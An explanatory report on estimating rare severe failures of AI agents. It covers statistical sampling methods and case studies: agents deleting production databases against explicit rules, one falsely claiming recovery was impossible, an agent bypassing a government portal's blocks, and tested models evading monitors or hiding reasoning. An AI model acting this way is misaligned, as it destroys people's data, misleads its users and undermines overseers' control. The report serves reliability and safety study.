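Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model don't have. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method called RARETRAP that needs only prompts and replies. It treats a severe failure as the last of several stages of increasing severity, F₁ to Fₘ. Each stage includes all the later ones, so the probability of reaching the last is

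P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

The tester sets each threshold so that one result in ten passes it, which makes every stage common enough to measure.

For the refund agent, severity could be the amount of money paid out wrongly. The shop would run 100 varied requests and keep the ten with the largest errors, which might all exceed $50. It would make small changes to those ten requests, keeping only changes whose errors still exceed $50, until it had 100 again. The worst ten of the new group might exceed $500, and the worst ten of the next group $5,000. If 20 of the 100 requests in the final group cost more than $50,000, the estimate is

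0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 20/100 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. This takes about 370 runs, while direct counting would need 100,000 to find 20 such failures. The estimate is rougher than a direct count of 20 would be, because many of the final requests are variations on the same few originals.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of wasteful behavior, extremely long replies and endless repetition. They estimated that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reaches 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of their prompts, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting does so on 0.034%, or about 1 in 3,000. The Claude estimate took 3,700 runs. Ordinary sampling would have found only about one such reply in that many runs.

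These percentages come from random strings of about 40 tokens, not messages that people had written, so they don't describe what customers would experience. The researchers drew the strings using the vocabulary of a small model, and when they used a different small model, some estimates changed by a factor of 50 or more. One Nvidia model wrote extremely long replies to 55% of one set of prompts and 0.9% of another. The researchers say their figures should be used to compare models on the same prompts, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence."

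The evidence for the method's accuracy is also limited. In four set-ups, Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five estimates with a direct count, and the average fell within the count's 95% interval each time. They make no claim about the method's accuracy for failures much rarer than these.

Splitting works best when a severe failure is an extreme version of a milder one, as a 20,000-token reply is of a 5,000-token reply. Yang and colleagues point out that many failures have no such scale. An agent either deletes important data or doesn't, and there may be no score that rises as it gets closer to doing so. The refund agent might overpay by $50 because it misreads dates, but rerun a whole batch because it misreads an error message. Searching for worse date errors would then never uncover the batch rerun.

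### Splitting within a reply

Splitting can also start from the model's unfinished replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through a batch of replies and group them by how likely each seems to end badly. They continue the riskier ones many times and drop some of the others. Each reply has a weight, and copies share the weight of the group they came from. If two of 100 unfinished replies look risky and the researchers make 50 copies in total from those two, each copy has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the replies that end badly.

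All the text comes from the original model, so there is no modified copy whose failures might differ. Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate is right on average however they group the replies. A good grouping only reduces the number of replies needed. But an estimate that is right on average can still usually be zero and occasionally be far too high. Their best signals of risk also come from inside the model, so an outside customer could not use them.

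Estimates of zero are a common problem with very rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that Wu and Hilton's search methods often find no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, so they estimate a probability of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead split failures into stages using the model's internal numbers. They argue that the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. Their method did better when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more.

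The shop is in the second position, because removing the reviewer too early would cost it far more than keeping her unnecessarily.

### From single replies to agents at work

Nearly all these experiments test a single reply to a single prompt, and most use small open models or prompts that researchers or other models wrote. None measures how often an agent with real permissions does severe harm during a long task.

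Long runs are a serious obstacle for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the modified copy's probability differs from the original's by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and about 21,000 over 1,000. A few runs could then dominate the estimate. Agents often write thousands of tokens per task. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations that multiplies the ratios across turns and uses a simulated user. However, they tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

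An agent's actions also change the systems it works on. Testers would not give a copy that fails one time in ten access to a live payment system, so they have to simulate the tools. As with Deployment Simulation, the estimate is then weak for actions that no earlier agent has taken. Splitting unfinished runs is similarly difficult, because the tester would have to save the state of every file and account at each pause and restore it for each copy.

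Researchers can also check these methods only where they already know the true probability. The direct counts behind the ALE method go down to a few failures in 100,000, while the refund agent's break-even rate is 1 in 1.25 million. Yang and colleagues checked far lower probabilities, but only for simple features of short texts.

For now, a high estimate is more useful to the shop than a low one. If a modified copy of the agent reruns the payments and the corrected failure rate for the original agent is 1 in 50,000, the shop has a concrete failure to investigate. An estimate of 1 in 10 million might mean that the agent is safe, or that the copy never found the way the agent fails.

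## What severe failures have agents caused, and how often?

Agents with real permissions have deleted companies' live databases and entered computer systems they weren't authorised to use. The best documented cases show what instructions the agent had, what stood in its way and what it did, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the tasks that ended well. The most useful figures on frequency come from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

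### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which lets customers create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes to the software. The agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to screenshots quoted by SFist (2025).

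The agent was working on the development version of the application, which is for trying out changes, but its permissions also reached the production database, and it deleted the live data there. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and called it unacceptable. His confirmation is good evidence because Replit had a strong reason to dispute the story if it was wrong.

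The obstacle that set the agent off is the least certain part of the case. The main account of it comes from the agent itself, which wrote afterwards that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware.

When Lemkin tried to recover the data, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work. That was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could still restore. Replit offered him a refund and began to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

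The freeze and the instruction to show changes first were both explicit, so an agent that followed instructions more reliably would not have caused this failure.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, it was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, the model to which METR gave a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened on Friday 24 April:

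1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes.
2. Its instructions included a rule against guessing and a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not requested. Git is a program that keeps track of versions of code.
3. A mismatch in the login credentials stopped the agent from continuing.
4. The agent looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but its cloud provider, Railway, accepted it for any operation.
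5. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume. This took nine seconds, and Railway's system asked for no confirmation.
6. The volume held the live database. Its backups disappeared with it.

The newest backup that Crane could reach was three months old. Rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

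The agent's instructions did not cover this action as clearly as Lemkin's had covered the deletion at Replit. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so an agent could have followed the git rule literally and still destroyed the database. The rule against guessing fits better, but only if the agent was guessing. Still, nobody had asked it to delete anything, and any competent engineer would have understood that the purpose of the git rule applied here too.

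### What Railway disputed

Crane published his account while the data was still missing. Railway recovered the data and then published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, but he and Crane disagreed about much of the rest.

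| | Crane, during the outage | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Railway's customers had no way to limit what a token could do | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Confirmation | Railway's system asked for none | Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older route the agent used deleted at once |
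| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | They looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway also kept disaster copies at another site |
| Recovery | Railway had given no answer after 30 hours | Railway restored all the data |

The severity of this failure depended as much on Railway's software as on the agent. When the agent asked to delete a volume, Railway's software deleted it immediately and removed the backups from the customer's view, so everything appeared to be lost. The same request through the dashboard would have left 48 hours to cancel it. Railway has since added that delay to the route the agent used, so the same mistake could now be cancelled in time.

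The disaster copies could also have ended the outage sooner. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News), but Crane had by then waited more than a day. A Railway employee told Chandler (2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*) that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the request.

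Neither Crane nor Railway is a neutral witness, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its own tools for AI agents. Crane's post also quotes a reply that Cooper sent him on X, then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) had found no statement from Cursor, which made the agent, or Anthropic, which made its model. The public evidence about the agent's part in the failure therefore consists mostly of Crane's post and the agent's replies to him.

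Another deletion happened that March, when the developer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the systems behind his course platform, DataTalks.Club. According to Chandler, the agent had created duplicates by mistake, and it deleted the production database while trying to remove them. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev, Crane and Lemkin all got their data back, but only because a copy had survived.

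### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle in its instructions. Crane presented the reply as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot.

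A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other reply. It takes in the conversation so far, including the record of its actions and the user's angry question, and produces text that is likely to follow. It has at best limited access to the computation that led to the deletion. The explanation may still be correct, but a wrong one could sound just as convincing.

Replit's agent shows why such replies deserve little trust. The one claim Lemkin could check was that a rollback would fail, and it was false. Nobody can check whether anything like panic happened inside the model. When asked to rate the disaster out of 100, the agent gave it 95, which mainly shows that it will give whatever kind of answer the user asks for.

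A session log could verify the statement in the PocketOS confession that the agent ran a destructive command without being asked. The confession also includes a claim about the cause, that the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging, which no log can confirm. The cause matters because it affects which remedy would work. A clear label might have stopped the agent if it mistook the volume for a test copy, but would have made no difference if it never considered what the volume held.

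Engineers could get better evidence by rebuilding the situation with fake data and running the agent in it a hundred times. They could then add the label, or reword the rule about git commands, and see whether the agent deletes the volume less often.

### An OpenAI agent in a government portal

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Albanese as saying that the portal blocked the agent and that the agent found a way around the blocks.

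The portal holds aggregate figures on healthcare use. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said it contained no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, and called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that the information the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI also told the government in a notice that the agent created a small test file on the server and deleted no data. The notice is quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

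According to these accounts, the agent took an out-of-scope action but did not cause a severe failure. OpenAI was running it in an internal evaluation, not as a product for a customer, and the timeline describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models.

The government also did not detect the breach before OpenAI reported it. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff found it a day and a half later.

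OpenAI found this incident in a review of old records that it began after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face. The review also changed the account of what happened in June. Marles said in September that contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", but according to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had also broken into a New South Wales government website in June and accessed historical non-public data.

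### Rates from the UK's tests

Unlike these incidents, AISI's tests cover a known number of runs, so they can be used to estimate a failure rate. In 122 runs during the summer of 2026, with internet access on and safeguards off, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8.2%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 4% to 15%.

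The 19 actions also occurred in fewer runs than the roughly 18 expected if they had been spread at random across all 122. Either an agent that went outside its task once was more likely to do so again, or some runs offered more opportunity than others. If the opportunity came from particular tasks that AISI ran several times, the results are not independent and the true interval is wider still.

In September, AISI reported on a simulation in which agents had the opportunity to attack systems outside their task, though nobody had asked them to. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked them in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI ran Astra without the programs that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The targets were simulated, so no real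 system was at risk.

In the AISI test, the newer model took the harmful action nearly five times as often. In the Princeton study's airline test, newer models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The two results are compatible, because the airline agent had only a short list of tools and could do little worse than issue a wrong refund or change a booking it should have left alone. The AISI figure also counts completed attacks, so it combines how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. A weaker model might try just as often and fail, but an increase in completed attacks means more damage whatever the reason.

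### What the test rates imply for ordinary work

The 8.2% and 29.2% figures are most informative about the risk that developers run when they test and train their own models. They do not estimate how often a customer's agent would go outside its task. AISI removed protections that public versions have, and an agent that can reach the whole internet, or a realistic simulation of a network, has far more ways to exceed its authority than one that can only look up orders and send refunds. The test conditions were closer to those of the Medicare case, in which an internal agent without the usual safeguards was searching the web.

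A shop could run a pilot of 35 refunds to test whether its agent takes out-of-scope actions in as many as 8.2% of them. If the rate were that high, the chance of seeing no such action in the pilot would be only 5%, so finding none would be good evidence that the rate is lower. Somebody would have to read the full record of what the agent did, not only check whether the customer got the right refund.

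The AISI figures could also be too low for some ordinary uses. A test run ends after one task, but an agent at work may run for months, with more chances to encounter an expired password or a broken service. It may also have access to a customer's real credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. If models behave more carefully when they recognise a test, that would also make the figures too low.

In tests under some conditions, current models go outside their task often enough for a tester to see it happen in a few dozen runs. An employer who gives an agent broad access and no safeguards should expect it to happen eventually.

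In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had problems with deception and with staying within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate these problems, since it gave up a release over them. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

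Deception also makes failure rates harder to measure, because an agent that misreports its actions can hide a failure from anyone who relies on its summary. But if developers hold back the models that do worst, released models should act outside their scope less often than tests of unreleased ones suggest.

### Why incident databases can't give a rate

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, but their growing totals do not reliably show whether failures are becoming more common, because they depend on which failures get reported. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, draws on three press articles, which exist because Crane wrote a post that people viewed more than 6.8 million times. A company that restored a backup and told nobody would probably never appear in the database. One famous deletion also makes journalists look for others, so the count can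 rise even while agents become safer.

Such entries also repeat errors from their sources or add new ones. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has an AI-generated summary that reports "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. The entry also lists real estate among the industries involved, although PocketOS mainly serves car-rental firms. Human reporters made mistakes too. Leib described Cursor as Railway's product, and a week after the recovery Chandler still wrote that PocketOS had ended up with a three-month-old backup. Anyone grading severity from these accounts would record a permanent loss that never happened.

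The AI Incident Database groups an event under an earlier entry, as a "variant", if both have the same causes, harms and AI system. The database can therefore have fewer entries than there were events. If a hundred companies lost a database in the same way, the number of entries might barely increase.

A more active search finds more cases but still can't provide a rate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or chatbot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, according to Chandler. Nobody knows how many tasks AI systems performed in those six months. The rate would be about 1 in 14,000 if they performed 10 million tasks, and about 1 in 14 million if they performed 10 billion. The refund agent's break-even rate of 1 in 1.25 million lies between the two, so the shop can't use the count to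 decide whether to keep its reviewer. The count also includes actions that may have done no harm and leaves out any that nobody noticed or published.

Near misses also go unreported. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent would have sent the same request, Railway's system would have refused it, and Crane would have had nothing to post. The agent's behavior would have been just as dangerous. Knowing about it would have been more useful, because failed attempts are likely to outnumber disasters and so give an earlier warning.

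OpenAI's search of its own records comes closer to a full count because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing a failure. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the company is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data, which costs more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organisations. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's timeline.

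Dividing the 100 affected organisations by the few billion runs gives one in tens of millions. This is not a failure rate, mainly because many of those runs may have given the agent no way to reach an outside system. The number of failures may also differ from 100, because the search is unfinished, several runs can affect one organisation, and OpenAI also notifies organisations when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. A meaningful rate would divide by the runs in which an agent had internet access and met a refusal, and only OpenAI has the records to count them.

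## Why does following instructions better not remove rare severe failures?

Following instructions more closely would probably have prevented the Replit deletion, which broke explicit rules, but perhaps not the PocketOS deletion. Developers report large gains in instruction following, but those gains may not extend to the rare situations in which an agent can do great harm.

### How researchers measure instruction following

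IFEval, the best-known test of instruction following, has 541 prompts that combine a writing task with one to three constraints that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that GPT-5 scored 95.9%. They also prepared ten versions of each prompt by rewording it, adding a harmless extra requirement or changing a detail such as the word count. GPT-5 got all ten versions right for only about 78% of the prompts.

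Models also score high on IFEval partly because it uses only 25 kinds of constraint and developers train on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced 58 new kinds, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, scored below 50% on these.

Some instructions are still hard for newer models. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had 17 models draft documents. In some tasks, each instruction applied to one section of an outline, such as an instruction to write that section in German. Others had no outline, and every instruction applied to the whole document. A program checked the mechanical instructions, and another model judged whether the text covered the required content.

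| Model | Instructions for one section | Instructions for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

A score is the weighted share of instructions the model satisfied, so 0.96 does not mean 96% of the documents were fully correct. If a model had an independent 96% chance of satisfying each of 20 instructions, it would satisfy all 20 in 44% of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but scored slightly lower in both columns. The judging model agreed only moderately well with human graders, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better.

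Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's models rank them by source, with the model provider's system message first, then the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally any text that tools return, such as web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a procedure:

1. Start with all possible replies and keep those that satisfy the highest-ranked instructions.
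2. Move down one rank and keep only the replies that satisfy its instructions too.
3. If that would leave no replies, ignore that rank's instructions.
4. Repeat until the last rank.

Under this procedure, the refund shop's $500 limit outranks a customer's demand for $800. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts while another model kept generating new attempts to make it break the higher-ranked rule. GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

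OpenAI's newest flagship does better still. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports a score of 99.99% when users try to override higher-ranked instructions.

These tests measure how often a model breaks an instruction, not how much damage that would cause. Leaving out a required word can count as one failure, the same as revealing a secret PIN.

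### Fewer errors and the same number of disasters

Suppose companies give a model 10 million tasks a day. One task in 10,000 puts it in a high-stakes situation, where a wrong action would do severe harm, and it takes the wrong action in 10% of these situations. Its rate of severe failure is

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

or 100 severe failures a day. In the rest of its work, the model makes an ordinary error in 5% of tasks. Now suppose a new version cuts that to 0.5% but behaves exactly as before in high-stakes situations.

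| | Old model | New model | New model with a tenth of the severe failure rate | The same safer model with ten times the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Ordinary errors a day | 500,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Severe failures a day | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

With the new model, people have 450,000 fewer errors to correct each day, but there are still 100 severe failures a day. If the severe failure rate also drops tenfold but companies respond by giving the model ten times as much work, the daily number of severe failures returns to 100. A shop whose workload stays the same then has a tenth of its earlier risk of a severe failure, but an insurer covering all the companies gets as many large claims as before.

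If one task in 10,000 involves a high-stakes situation, about 95% of benchmarks made of 500 random tasks would contain none. To observe the model in 100 such situations, a tester would need about a million random tasks or would have to create the situations deliberately.

The example shows that the two failure rates can move separately, but it assumes that the 10% stays the same. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on why agents fail in high-stakes situations.

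### Training that rewards a good average

Parulekar and Liu argue that training models to minimise average error leaves them prone to very bad outputs on a few rare inputs. They give this as a reason for their research and don't test it, but the example shows why it is plausible. The old model fails at 5.0005% of its tasks. Eliminating every severe failure would lower that figure by 0.001 percentage points, while a single task in a 500-task benchmark changes the score by 0.2 percentage points. A developer who picks the version with the best average could choose one that fails in 20% of high-stakes situations without noticing.

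If the developer weighted failures by cost, it would give priority to the severe ones. At the refund shop's costs of $20 per ordinary error and $2 million per severe failure, the old model's ordinary errors cost an average of $1 per task, while its severe failures cost an average of $20 per task. But a million random training tasks would include only about 100 high-stakes situations, so the developer would still have to create more.

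Training can also improve the behavior that developers reward while making other behavior worse. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a small model for satisfying constraints, which raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its score on their new constraints from 25.5 to 44.6. But its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general reply quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task when, for example, a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word.

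*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found a similar side effect. Training models to be warmer raised their chance of answering incorrectly by an average of 7.43 percentage points on tests that covered medical reasoning and common falsehoods. Neither experiment measured severe failures, but both show that improving one quality can make another worse, and the same could happen to behavior in high-stakes situations.

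However, training a model to follow instructions on mostly harmless tasks can also make it safer on harmful ones. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or always including a certain word. When they gave it a written safety policy and tested it on unsafe requests, its rate of unsafe behavior was 0.7%, down from 6.6% before the training.

On a separate set of tests, the training raised compliance from 83% to 95% when a user contradicted the developer, but compliance stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system message. Training can therefore improve how a model handles one kind of conflict between instructions without improving how it handles a closely related kind.

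### Instructions that leave out the danger

An agent can follow every instruction and still do severe harm if the instructions don't mention the danger, as when the refund agent reruns a day's payments. A perfect score on IFEval wouldn't rule this out, because IFEval measures whether a model satisfies the constraints stated in the prompt.

Sometimes following an instruction causes the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes a coding agent, warns that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently delete files. The user may have wanted to remove only temporary files. An agent that takes the words literally will do more damage than one that considers what the user would want to keep.

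The shop could write more rules, but it can only write rules against dangers it has foreseen. The length of the list is a smaller problem, and it need not overwhelm a strong model. Goldstein and colleagues measured how well models followed the instructions for one section as the researchers added instructions to other sections. Each step up in the number of instructions elsewhere lowered the score by about 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

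A general rule, such as asking for approval before doing anything irreversible, covers dangers that the shop hasn't foreseen. But the agent must still recognise that rerunning a batch is irreversible. More capable models should be better at recognising this, so omissions from the instructions may matter less as models improve, but the instruction-following tests don't measure that ability.

### Why a written prohibition can't block an action

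A rule in the prompt such as "never delete a table" makes a model much less likely to write a delete command, but it doesn't stop the command from running if the model writes one anyway. If the model's database account doesn't have permission to delete tables, the database will reject the command.

A very small probability of severe failure might be good enough. If a model obeyed the relevant rule in 99.99% of the example's high-stakes situations, it would fail severely once in 100 million tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, that is one severe failure every ten days. This rate is 80 times lower than the refund agent's break-even rate of 1 in 1.25 million. If Astra's score on OpenAI's test applied to such situations, there would be much less reason to use a human reviewer.

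There is little reason to expect better instruction-following to remove rare severe failures. OpenAI measured the 99.99% figure on attempts to override instructions, which it generated with the same kind of automated attacker it had used to train the model. The PocketOS agent ran into a login problem, with no attacker involved.

Small changes in wording can also cause failures. Dong and colleagues found that changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many of the small model Qwen3-8B's passes into failures. Angell and colleagues found that harmful replies were similarly sensitive to wording. A model that follows a rule in every tested wording may therefore follow it less reliably in the wording a customer uses.

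### Grading that rewards guesses

An agent that is unsure what a command will do can ask someone, but its training may discourage this. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards a model for guessing. Suppose a correct result earns one point, while a wrong result or a question earns nothing. If an agent has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and asking earns none, so always guessing maximizes its score.

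If a wrong result costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

The agent should ask unless it is more than 90% sure when the penalty for a mistake is 9 points, or more than 99.999% sure when the penalty is 99,999 points. Wrongly deleting a customer's database warrants a penalty near the second, while a wrong date in a draft email warrants almost none. An agent trained with the same penalty for all mistakes would ask too rarely before the deletion or too often about the email.

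If developers rewarded caution without limit, a model could avoid every mistake by refusing to do anything. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

There is less evidence that grading causes severe failures in agents. The PocketOS agent's claim that it had guessed is weak evidence. OpenAI added instructions for its Codex agent to check with the user before proceeding when their edits conflict. This suggests OpenAI thought agents asked too rarely in this situation, but it isn't evidence that grading was the reason.

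### Longer tasks and less consistent errors

Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding that recurs every time, but they may do little about random slips. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error was random. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same in every run, as when a refund agent always rejects claims in a foreign currency. Variance is the part that changes from run to run. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

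Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and with the number of actions it took. Hard questions take longer, which could explain part of the rise, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

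Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a tester who reruns a dangerous situation a few times may never see the failure. Averaging several answers to a question reduces the variance, but an agent can't do the same with actions it has already taken, such as payments.

This is weaker evidence about severe failures than it may seem, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the variance itself falls. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.20, half of it variance, to 0.05, 80% of it variance. Its errors have become less consistent, but the variance has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04, so random mistakes are a smaller problem than before. The researchers also did not measure how much harm the errors would do, and the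 commercial models they tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) date from 2025.

### Better models get more access

Employers tend to give a better agent more to do, which can offset its improvement. Suppose the refund shop upgrades its agent and lets it use the whole payment system. High-stakes situations rise from one task in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the old agent failed in 10% of those situations and the new one fails in 1%, the rate of severe failure stays at 1 in 100,000 tasks.

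OpenAI's products have moved in this direction. The company launched the cloud version of its coding agent without internet access, then let users turn access on for each project because users wanted the choice. In September 2026, it updated Astra's system card with information about "always-on agents" that run on the model. An agent that runs all day has greater exposure than one that answers a single request, even with the same permissions.

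This is the history of one company's products, and nobody has published figures on how fast agents' permissions are growing overall. But an employer who widens an agent's access after a year without incidents is relying on a record from when the agent had less access. If the agent couldn't rerun a batch during that year, the employer can't tell from the record whether it would rerun one if it could.

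Unlike the other mechanisms, this one is entirely under the employer's control. An employer that upgrades its agent without changing the agent's permissions keeps the full benefit of the improvement.

### Will capability bring reliability?

Severe failures will probably become rarer as models improve. Many of them are plain violations of instructions, as at Replit, and newer models broke rules much less often in the Princeton study's airline test. Developers can also train models to avoid a specific kind of severe failure once they know about it.

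OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task, so it added a simulated user to training who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. It also created a test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also has sections on accidental data destruction and on asking users to confirm actions.

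Such training avoids the problem with averages by making a rare situation common enough for the model to learn from. It works best for dangers that developers already know about. An agent trained to preserve a user's edits may also become more careful with databases, but someone would have to test that.

The results for Astra are more direct evidence of progress. OpenAI found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or losing data, in realistic tests of web browsing and office work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behavior.

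If one task in 10,000 were high-stakes, the simulation would have included about five such tasks. At a 10% failure rate on those tasks, there would more likely than not have been no severe failures. The flags therefore probably reflect behavior more common than the disasters in the example. Halving that behavior is a real gain, but it doesn't show that the rarest failures have also halved.

The flags may also miss some misbehavior. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. These findings come mainly from tests that pushed the model to avoid detection, so the behavior may have had little effect on ordinary coding tasks. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish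 reliability across settings".

Below 100% accuracy, equally accurate agents can differ in how predictable their failures are. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model capable enough to be right 100% of the time would also be perfectly consistent, so there would be no need to measure its reliability separately. But they note that current models are far from 100% and that researchers keep designing harder tests.

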